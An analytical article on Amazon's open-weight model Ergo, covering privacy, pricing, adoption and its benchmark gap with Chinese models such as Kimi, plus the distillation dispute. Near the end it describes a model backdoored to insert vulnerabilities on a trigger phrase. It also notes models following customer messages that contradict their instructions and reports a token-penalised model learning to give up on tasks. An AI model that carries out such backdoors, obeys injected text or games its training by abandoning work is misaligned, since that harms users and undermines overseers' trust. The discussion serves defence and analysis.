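Agents leave a detailed record of a company's work, including the instructions employees gave, the files the agents opened, the results of each step and the corrections people made. This record, sometimes called "context exhaust", can be worth more than the files themselves because it shows how the company makes decisions. For example, if an insurer's staff correct an agent's assessment of 10,000 claims, those corrections could train another model to assess claims the way that insurer does.

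A year before Ergo's release, SiliconANGLE (2025) argued that companies gain their advantage by shaping data to fit their own work, and that AI labs require customers to move this data into the labs' systems. With open weights, a company can instead bring the model into its own private section of a cloud.

The privacy argument is strongest for a company that would otherwise send its data directly to an AI lab. It is weaker for a company choosing between Ergo and Claude on Bedrock, because the company's prompts would go to Amazon's service either way. That company would have to compare the two models' terms to find out whether Ergo offered more privacy.

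Customers who use Ergo on Bedrock have to trust Amazon to keep its privacy promises. A company that hosts Ergo on its own premises doesn't have to send prompts to anyone, but it has to secure the server and the stored records itself. A company with a small security team could end up with less protection than Amazon provides.

Even when a company hosts the model itself, search terms and other submitted data still leave the company if an agent searches the web or uses another company's software. To prevent this, the company also has to restrict the agent's tools.

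Customers who download a model also control how long it stays available to them. According to eWeek, once AWS had classed Nova Premier as "Legacy" ahead of its retirement, new customers could no longer get access, and existing customers could lose access after 15 days without using it. AWS didn't move their applications to a replacement automatically, so they had to choose and test one before September. Amazon could withdraw Ergo from Bedrock in the same way, but a company with its own copy could keep using it.

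Open weights don't show customers what data a model was trained on. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said in July that people "want to know what is the data that goes into it", according to Fortune (2026). He was speaking about organisations that serve vulnerable people, who may refuse to use a system they don't trust. Fortune noted that most makers of open-weight models don't fully reveal their training data.

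### Evidence that businesses want open models

Databricks, a data-software company, runs Unity Gateway, which passes customers' requests to AI models. Millward reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November.

The figure covers one company's customers, who may not be typical. It also measures shares, so it doesn't show that customers used closed models less. The closed share fell from 92.7 to 69.1 per cent, but customers still sent more tokens through closed models in November than in July if total traffic rose by more than 34 per cent. A few large customers running busy agents could also account for much of the change.

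If open-weight models cost a fifth as much per token as closed ones, their 30.9 per cent share of tokens would account for only about 8 per cent of spending. Customers would benefit from the lower prices, but Amazon would need to handle a very large volume of work to earn much from such cheap tokens. The November figure predates Ergo's release, so it shows demand for open-weight models in general.

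Companies might be switching because AI has cost them more than they planned. Millward reports that 59 per cent of senior executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini said their AI spending had significantly exceeded expectations or budgets, by 24 per cent on average. A company that budgeted $100 for AI models and spent $124 could return to its budget by moving $30 of that spending to a model that did the same work for a fifth of the price.

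However, the survey relies on executives' own accounts, and a project can exceed its budget because it succeeded and more employees used it. AI spending may also include staff, consultants and software, and a cheaper model wouldn't reduce those costs. Capgemini's research connects the unexpected costs to interest in cheaper models, including open-weight ones, but companies can also save money by choosing a smaller closed model.

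Consultants who work with AWS customers report similar interest. Deloitte started a practice in September to build applications with open-weight models, and its AI lead for AWS work called Ergo "a step in the right direction". Presidio, an IT services company, has found that models with fewer than 100 billion parameters can do a good amount of coding work. It is giving about 50 of its heaviest AI users more powerful laptops that can run small models. Both companies have a financial interest in new models because they can earn money by helping customers adopt them.

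Presidio's experiment also points to a risk for Amazon, which is that some customers who want cheaper AI may not need a model as large as Ergo. If a laptop can handle their simpler tasks and they buy a closed model for the hardest ones, Ergo has to compete for the tasks in between.

DeSantis also says customers want a competitive open model from an American company, because of concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply.

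### Selling Claude and GPT alongside Ergo

Amazon has a large financial interest in the companies whose models compete with Ergo. Stan puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $33 billion. Anthropic also uses Trainium and sells its models through Bedrock. OpenAI's models are on Bedrock too, and OpenAI has committed to buying several gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to 虎嗅网. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Stan points out that Bedrock earns money whichever company's model customers choose.

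Amazon doesn't earn the same amount from each, however. If a customer moves the example task from Opus 5.5 to Ergo, the payment to Bedrock falls from $2.20 to $0.41. Amazon takes in more from the cheaper sale only if it would have kept less than about 19 per cent of the $2.20, including anything Anthropic paid it for computing. It also has to pay for running Ergo out of the $0.41. Lower prices may lead customers to run more tasks, but they would have to run more than five times as many to spend the same amount.

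The conflict is limited because the models suit different work. Amazon's private benchmark is a useful guide, especially for Amazon's engineers, because its tasks come from their company. Ergo fails 34.6 per cent of the software-engineering tasks but costs $1.41 per task, compared with about $14 for Opus 5.5.

A team with both models could try Ergo first and use Opus 5.5 only for the failures. The average cost per task would be

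$1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10 ≈ $6.29

This is 55 per cent less than using Opus 5.5 for everything, and the team would solve at least as many tasks. The method works only if the team can recognise a failure cheaply, for instance by running automated tests.

On the longest tasks, it makes more sense to start with the stronger model, Opus 5.5. Ergo fails 79.5 per cent of the Ultra Long Horizon tasks. If the cost ratio were the same for these tasks, trying Ergo first would save only about 10 per cent, and the team would often lose hours before starting again with Opus. Amazon can therefore offer Ergo for routine work and still sell a lot of Claude for difficult projects. The two will compete more directly if later versions of Ergo improve on long tasks.

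### Ergo among Amazon's other announcements

At re:Invent, Amazon announced several other products for companies that use agents. Garman said in an interview before his keynote that AWS thinks about "agents as the customers" (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*). An agent can use far more computing than a person would, because it may search several databases, start other agents and keep working after the employee who gave it the task has gone home.

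Hinchcliffe sees Ergo as one part of a larger plan to supply what agents need:

| Product | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ergo | A model to do the work |
| Context | A shared record of what a company's data and terms mean |
| DuckDB | A more consistent way to analyse data |
| Greenlight | Enforceable rules on what agents may do |
| Bedrock Gateway | Control over spending on models |

Greenlight shows why a company might want more than a good model. Suppose a retailer doesn't want its agents to approve refunds above $500. It could put this limit in the prompt, but a model sometimes ignores an instruction, or follows a customer's message that contradicts it. A separate program that checks each refund before it goes through would block any above $500, whatever the model produced.

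Hinchcliffe argues that AWS wants to govern agents' work even when the agents run on another company's model. On this view, Amazon is trying to make up for its weakness in models with strength in the controls that large companies need. It could then benefit from the growth of agents even if most customers preferred Claude to Ergo. Hinchcliffe also warns that only some of the announced products were available at once, while others were in invitation-only previews or due in 2027.

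Brian Gracely and Brandon Whichard, the hosts of The Enterprise AI Show, gave the keynote a B and wondered whether Greenlight and Context would solve real problems or just give companies more to maintain. Whichard considered Ergo the biggest announcement of the conference, but said he would rather stay in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than set up the extra software he would need to try Ergo.

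## Ergo and the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies have made most of the strongest open-weight models since early 2025. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presents Ergo as a rival to them. In Amazon's benchmark table, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored far higher than every earlier American open-weight model on most public tests. Ergo reduces that gap by more than half, but Kimi still scores higher on eight of the nine public tests.

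### The main competitors

| Model | Maker | Country | Total parameters | Weights released (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion | Early November |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China | 744 billion in GLM 5.1, an earlier version | 28 August |
| Ergo | Amazon | US | 1.1 trillion | 1 December |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | US | 816 billion | 15 October |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | US | 594 billion | November |
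| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | US | 550 billion | 4 June |
| Beam | Reflection AI | US | 501 billion | 16 October |

The figure for Kimi's size comes from Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Like Ergo, Kimi has a context of about a million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, but it also accepts images. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) explains that Z.ai is the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu. Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) reports that Meta and the start-up Reflection AI released their models a day apart.

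Several of these companies sold access to a model before they released its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and posted the weights about two weeks later, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety tests because GLM 5.3 is good at cybersecurity work, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Thinking Machines planned to wait about a week for outside safety testing, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Amazon released Ergo's weights and its paid service on the same day.

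### How Chinese developers took the lead

American companies led at first. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, as the first open model that approached the frontier. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of 18 key open-weight models. Of the eight from 2023 and 2024, Meta made four, the French company Mistral two and China's DeepSeek two. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The list is one researcher's selection, but benchmark results from 2026 are consistent with the shift toward Chinese models.

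When Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, the model became the highest-scoring American open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It scored 47.7, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Nvidia's own comparison gave Nemotron 54 per cent on an older version of Terminal-Bench, behind Kimi K2.6 with 67 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.1, with 64. Nemotron did better than both at following instructions. Over the summer, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai released GLM 5.3, and the two tied for first place among open models on the index.

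One explanation for the American delay is a shortage of researchers rather than money. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, argues that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while the rest are spread across a hundred start-ups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed. Patel thinks Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as those at the American labs but have far less computing power.

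Beam's results support the point about money. Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which Beam attempted tasks more than 100 million times, according to Marshall. Beam scored 42.0 on DeepSWE in Amazon's tests, compared with 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Beam is much smaller, however, and Reflection designed it for everyday work.

Government policy also differs. According to Interconnects, Lambert's blog and podcast, Chinese President Xi Jinping used a 2026 speech to commit directly to openness and open source as a strategy, but gave little detail.

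### The gap before and after Ergo

Amazon's table lets readers compare Kimi's lead over the best American open-weight model with and without Ergo. Inkling 2 Small was the best of the earlier American models on every public test except AutomationBench-AA, where Muse Spark Open was ahead. The comparison excludes Mistral Large 4, which is also in the table, because Mistral is a French company.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best earlier American model | Ergo | Kimi's lead before Ergo | Kimi's lead after |
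|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 29.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 3.4 | −2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 | 12.9 | 46.2 | 50.4 | 17.1 |
| ProgramBench | 24.1 | 12.2 | 23.5 | 11.9 | 0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 14.4 |
| FrontierML | 29.6 | 8.8 | 24.5 | 20.8 | 5.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3 | 49.7 | 70.0 | 23.6 | 3.3 |
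| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (Elo) | 1672 | 1527 | 1615 | 145 | 57 |

On seven of the nine tests, Kimi still leads, but by less than half as much as before. The largest change in points is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where its lead fell from the equivalent of about 33 of the 66 tasks to about 11. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi's earlier lead of 145 points meant that its work should win about 70 per cent of comparisons. Against Ergo, it should win 58 per cent.

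GDPval-AA is the only test on which Ergo does not change the gap, because Inkling 2 Small is still the best American model there. Ergo is 2.8 points behind Kimi on this test.

Kimi beats Ergo on eight of nine benchmarks, but its advantage is smaller than that count suggests. It leads by 0.6 points on ProgramBench, and its leads on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA are small enough to be due to chance. On FrontierML, Amazon tested Ergo itself but took Kimi's score from a leaderboard, so differences in how the tests were run could explain part of Kimi's 5.1-point lead. Kimi is clearly ahead on the two Terminal-Bench tests. Ergo's only win, on FrontierSWE v2, is also too narrow to be strong evidence, because that benchmark has only 34 tasks.

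Unfair testing by Amazon doesn't seem to explain the low scores of American open-weight models before Ergo. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Small 13 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost exactly Amazon's figure.

Ergo scores higher than GLM 5.3 on eight of the nine public benchmarks and lower only on GDPval-AA. Inkling 2 Small scored higher than GLM 5.3 on only two. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the only Chinese model in Amazon's table that generally scores higher than Ergo, though the table has no models from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

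The Artificial Analysis index shows a similar change. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the current version and Ergo scored 38. The Register reported a score of 47 for Kimi, which would put the Chinese lead at 16 points before Ergo and nine after it. Lambert, speaking from memory on the podcast, put Kimi in the "low 40s", which would make the remaining lead smaller.

Kimi's scores may also slightly overstate how good it is. Lambert thinks even the best open models are tuned to some extent to do well on benchmarks, and he found that users' first reactions to Kimi K3.1 Pro were mixed.

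### Model size and release date

The comparison is uneven because Kimi has about 2.5 times as many parameters as Ergo. On the podcast, Florian Brand said Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. A company that owns an H200 server can therefore run Ergo but would need more hardware for Kimi.

Size alone doesn't explain the scores. Nemotron 3 Ultra has the same number of active parameters as Ergo but solved no tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Muse Spark Open is larger than Inkling 2 Small in both total and active parameters but scored less than half as high on the same test.

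The number of tokens a model generates also matters. Inkling 2 Small has only 17 billion active parameters, but Artificial Analysis found that it produced about 150,000 output tokens per task on its index, roughly four times as many as its predecessor. For the same amount of computation, leaving out attention, a model with Ergo's 55 billion active parameters could generate only about 46,000 tokens:

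150,000 × 17 ÷ 55 ≈ 46,000

A small model that reasons at length can therefore cost as much to run as a large one that answers quickly. Reflection tried to address this by penalising Beam for unnecessary tokens during training. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way can learn to give up on tasks, because giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection therefore did much more reinforcement learning, until Beam learned to succeed at tasks while using few tokens. Benchmark tables that list only scores, like Amazon's, don't show this efficiency.

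Amazon released Ergo more than five weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, but even with that extra time, Ergo scored 17.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Five weeks is a long time at the current pace. In the earlier comparison of Anthropic's models, the best closed-model score on that test rose from 23.6 to 57.9 between late May and early September, or about 2.5 points a week.

The size of the gap before Ergo also depends on the date chosen. Kimi's weights and Inkling 2 Small both came out in November, so the 50.4-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 had existed for only a few weeks. In September, the comparison would have been between GLM 5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 36.9 and zero respectively in Amazon's tests. Both gaps are large, but neither had stayed the same for years.

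The next releases could change the ranking again. Lambert wrote in late October that he expected another major Chinese model, perhaps GLM 6 or Kimi 3.5, within two or three months. Nvidia has announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027.

### Measuring the gap in months

Researchers often express the gap between models in months. Lambert finds the closed models that an open model has overtaken on a combined benchmark and checks how old they are. On the 2 December podcast, he put Ergo six months behind the closed frontier. He estimated the usual lag at four to six months for Chinese open-weight models and eight to nine for American ones.

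By these estimates, American open-weight models used to be two to five months behind Chinese ones, and Ergo is at most two months behind. Lambert said this was the first time an American open-weight model's lag had been in the same range as the Chinese models' and that it "could be a very big change". Brand, who had guessed a lag of four to five months for Ergo, said that everyone in the United States now seemed to be releasing open models. Both have reasons to welcome this, because Lambert builds open models and has campaigned for more American ones, and Brand works at Prime Intellect, a company in the same field.

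The six-month figure is inexact because it depends on which closed model Ergo is compared with. Lambert named GPT-5.5 as the model that Ergo had overtaken, but GPT-5.5 was already leading another ranking in April, so it was at least seven months old when Ergo came out. Six months is closer to the age of Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Lambert may have been counting from the first closed model that Ergo failed to beat, which would also be a reasonable starting point.

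Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, based on its combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is at the lower end of Lambert's range for Chinese models, which made up nearly all the leading open-weight releases in that period.

The choice of tests can greatly change the result. IT之家 reports Z.ai's claim that GLM 5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, level with Fable 5, which was then about ten weeks old. But GLM 5.3 scored 8.1 on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench Science, below even Opus 4.8, which came out in May. For a buyer who wanted a research assistant, GLM 5.3 would have been much further behind than on the index.

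Artificial Analysis then changed its index in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the old version, but it ranked behind eight closed models on the new one. Lambert thinks the old index made open models look better than they were, and he attributes much of the change to harder science tests.

The old index consisted mostly of fairly short tasks with a clear goal, whereas a test like ProgramBench requires a model to explore before working out what the solution should look like. Brand suggests that the results are uneven because Moonshot's training prepared Kimi better for the short, clearly defined tasks. Amazon's results fit this explanation. Kimi beats GPT-6 Astra by 6.7 points on DeepSWE but gets less than half of Astra's score on ProgramBench.

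Lambert (2026) wrote in April, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that treating the gap as a single number hides which capabilities a model has. The same applies to the gap between Ergo and Kimi. A company that automates office software would find them nearly equal, while one that gives an agent difficult work in a terminal would find Kimi well ahead.

### Downloads and use by businesses

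A high score doesn't guarantee that people will use a model. Download counts are one measure of popularity, but they are hard to interpret. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated test may download the same files every night. Lambert says the open-model economy is very hard to measure because its most valuable parts run on private infrastructure.

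There is better evidence that American businesses use Chinese models, though little of it is precise. Marshall reports that many American companies are adopting them because they cost less. In July, Hsiao (2026) found in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Their customers may therefore depend on a Chinese model without knowing it. The Databricks figures on the growing use of open-weight models don't separate Chinese models from American ones.

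Ergo could win some of these customers because it competes on price as well as ability. Until December, a company that preferred an American open-weight model usually had to accept weaker results. In Amazon's own test, Ergo cost slightly less per coding task than Kimi. It is also cheaper per token than Muse Spark Open, which four hosting companies offered at launch for $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

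However, many customers don't need the highest-scoring model. Antonoglou told Marshall that the models generating the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, are mid-sized ones built for everyday work. Lambert made a similar criticism of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying that on well-defined coding tasks, the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash isn't far behind and is much faster. Ergo has to compete with these models too. Its total size is much larger than that of most of them, though it generates output quickly on Amazon's chips.

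### Why buyers care where a model comes from

According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. DeSantis gave security, regulation and continuity of supply as the reasons. Amazon benefits if customers believe this, since it now sells an American alternative. These reasons apply differently to companies that use a Chinese developer's online service than to companies that run the weights on their own machines.

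The main security worry about Chinese models is that private data will reach a foreign company or government. A service run from China does raise that concern seriously, because every prompt goes there. With downloaded weights the objection is weak, because whoever runs the model controls how secure the data is, regardless of who trained it. A company that can't run its own server can use a host in its own country.

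The software that comes with a model still carries some risk. Moonshot's Hugging Face page shows how to load Kimi K3.1 Pro with a common Python library, using a setting that lets code from Moonshot's repository run on the user's computer. A careful company would read that code first or use serving software that doesn't need it. The page's vLLM command leaves the setting out.

Hidden behaviour in the weights is harder to check. A developer could in principle train a model to write secure code in most situations but insert a vulnerability when a certain phrase appears. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. The risk is greatest for agents that can change software or operate other systems. Reviewing the code an agent writes and limiting its access reduce the risk whichever country the model comes from. An American buyer might still trust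 Amazon more, because it could sue Amazon and Amazon has a large business to lose.

Regulation is a stronger reason, since running a model privately doesn't exempt a company from the law. A government could forbid its contractors to use Chinese models, or a bank might want to avoid having to explain its use of one to its regulator. Lambert thinks a single cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could lead to such models being withdrawn from the American market, although he believes that would be bad policy. Moonshot, which seems aware of the concern, said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

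If Kimi were banned, a company using it through an American host could lose access overnight. A company running its own copy would still have a working model but might no longer have the right to use it, and in that case would have to replace it in every product. The cost of replacement is a reason to consider a model's origin before choosing it, even for a company that thinks a ban is unlikely.

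Continued supply depends less on the developer's nationality. A buyer of Kimi or Ergo can keep a downloaded copy but can't be sure of getting the next version. Chinese developers may stop releasing weights, or American limits on chip exports may slow them down. American supply has also been fragile. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Lambert warned that the company would very likely stop funding open models. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, NPR reported, so the warning may not come true. Amazon retired most of its Nova models within two years of launching the family.

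*Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Reflection's chief executive as saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open." This argument applies equally to Kimi, Beam and Ergo, because customers get a copy of each, so the case for an American model has to rest on trust and regulation.

Companies that prefer American models give up much less performance with Ergo than with earlier ones, because it comes much closer to Kimi on most public tests. Even a modest worry about regulation could justify choosing Ergo for office automation, but a company would need a stronger reason to choose it for hard terminal work.

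### The dispute over distillation

American officials say that Chinese developers narrowed the gap largely by distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects its answers, removes the poor ones and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. The technique is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

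Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to find out how developers use the technique. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the report. It gives several examples from published research:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
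- In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers at the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate several programming agents.

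A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, 5,000 answers averaging 10,000 tokens each would cost about $1,000, and the student model's developer could reuse them in every later training run. Distillation can weaken the effect of American export limits on powerful chips, though it can't copy all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for those chips.

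American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. US Commerce Department officials warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitment. On 8 September, three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

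Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't instruct companies to distill American models.

The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its own account, since the official's supports tighter controls and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

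The published examples show that Chinese researchers distil American models, but they do not show that distillation explains the success of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they involve older teachers and much smaller students. Kimi beats every closed model in Amazon's table on DeepSWE, including Fable 5.2. A model trained only to imitate its teachers would be unlikely to beat them all, so Moonshot probably did a good deal of further training, such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks with automatic tests. Distillation could still have saved Moonshot months of work at an earlier stage.

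The lag of about four months is also inconclusive. Distillation would produce such a delay because a student model can learn from a teacher model only after the teacher is available. Ordinary competition would also produce one, because a rival needs time to work out how to do what it has seen is possible. The most direct test would be to retrain Kimi without any distilled data and compare the scores, but only Moonshot could do that, at great expense.

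The coming months may provide weaker evidence. Anthropic described its defences against distillation on 12 October and OpenAI followed on 20 November, according to the notes to Lambert's podcast. If these defences work and distillation was the main cause of China's progress, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. However, on 16 November Washington announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which could also cause a slowdown.

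Borrowing from Chinese models raises fewer legal questions, because American developers who build on Kimi or GLM use weights released under licences that allow it. Ergo is an American model that other developers can also learn from, since its licence doesn't forbid training on its output. But a Chinese company trying to copy the strongest American models would gain less from Ergo than from Opus 5.5, especially on long projects, where Ergo is weakest.
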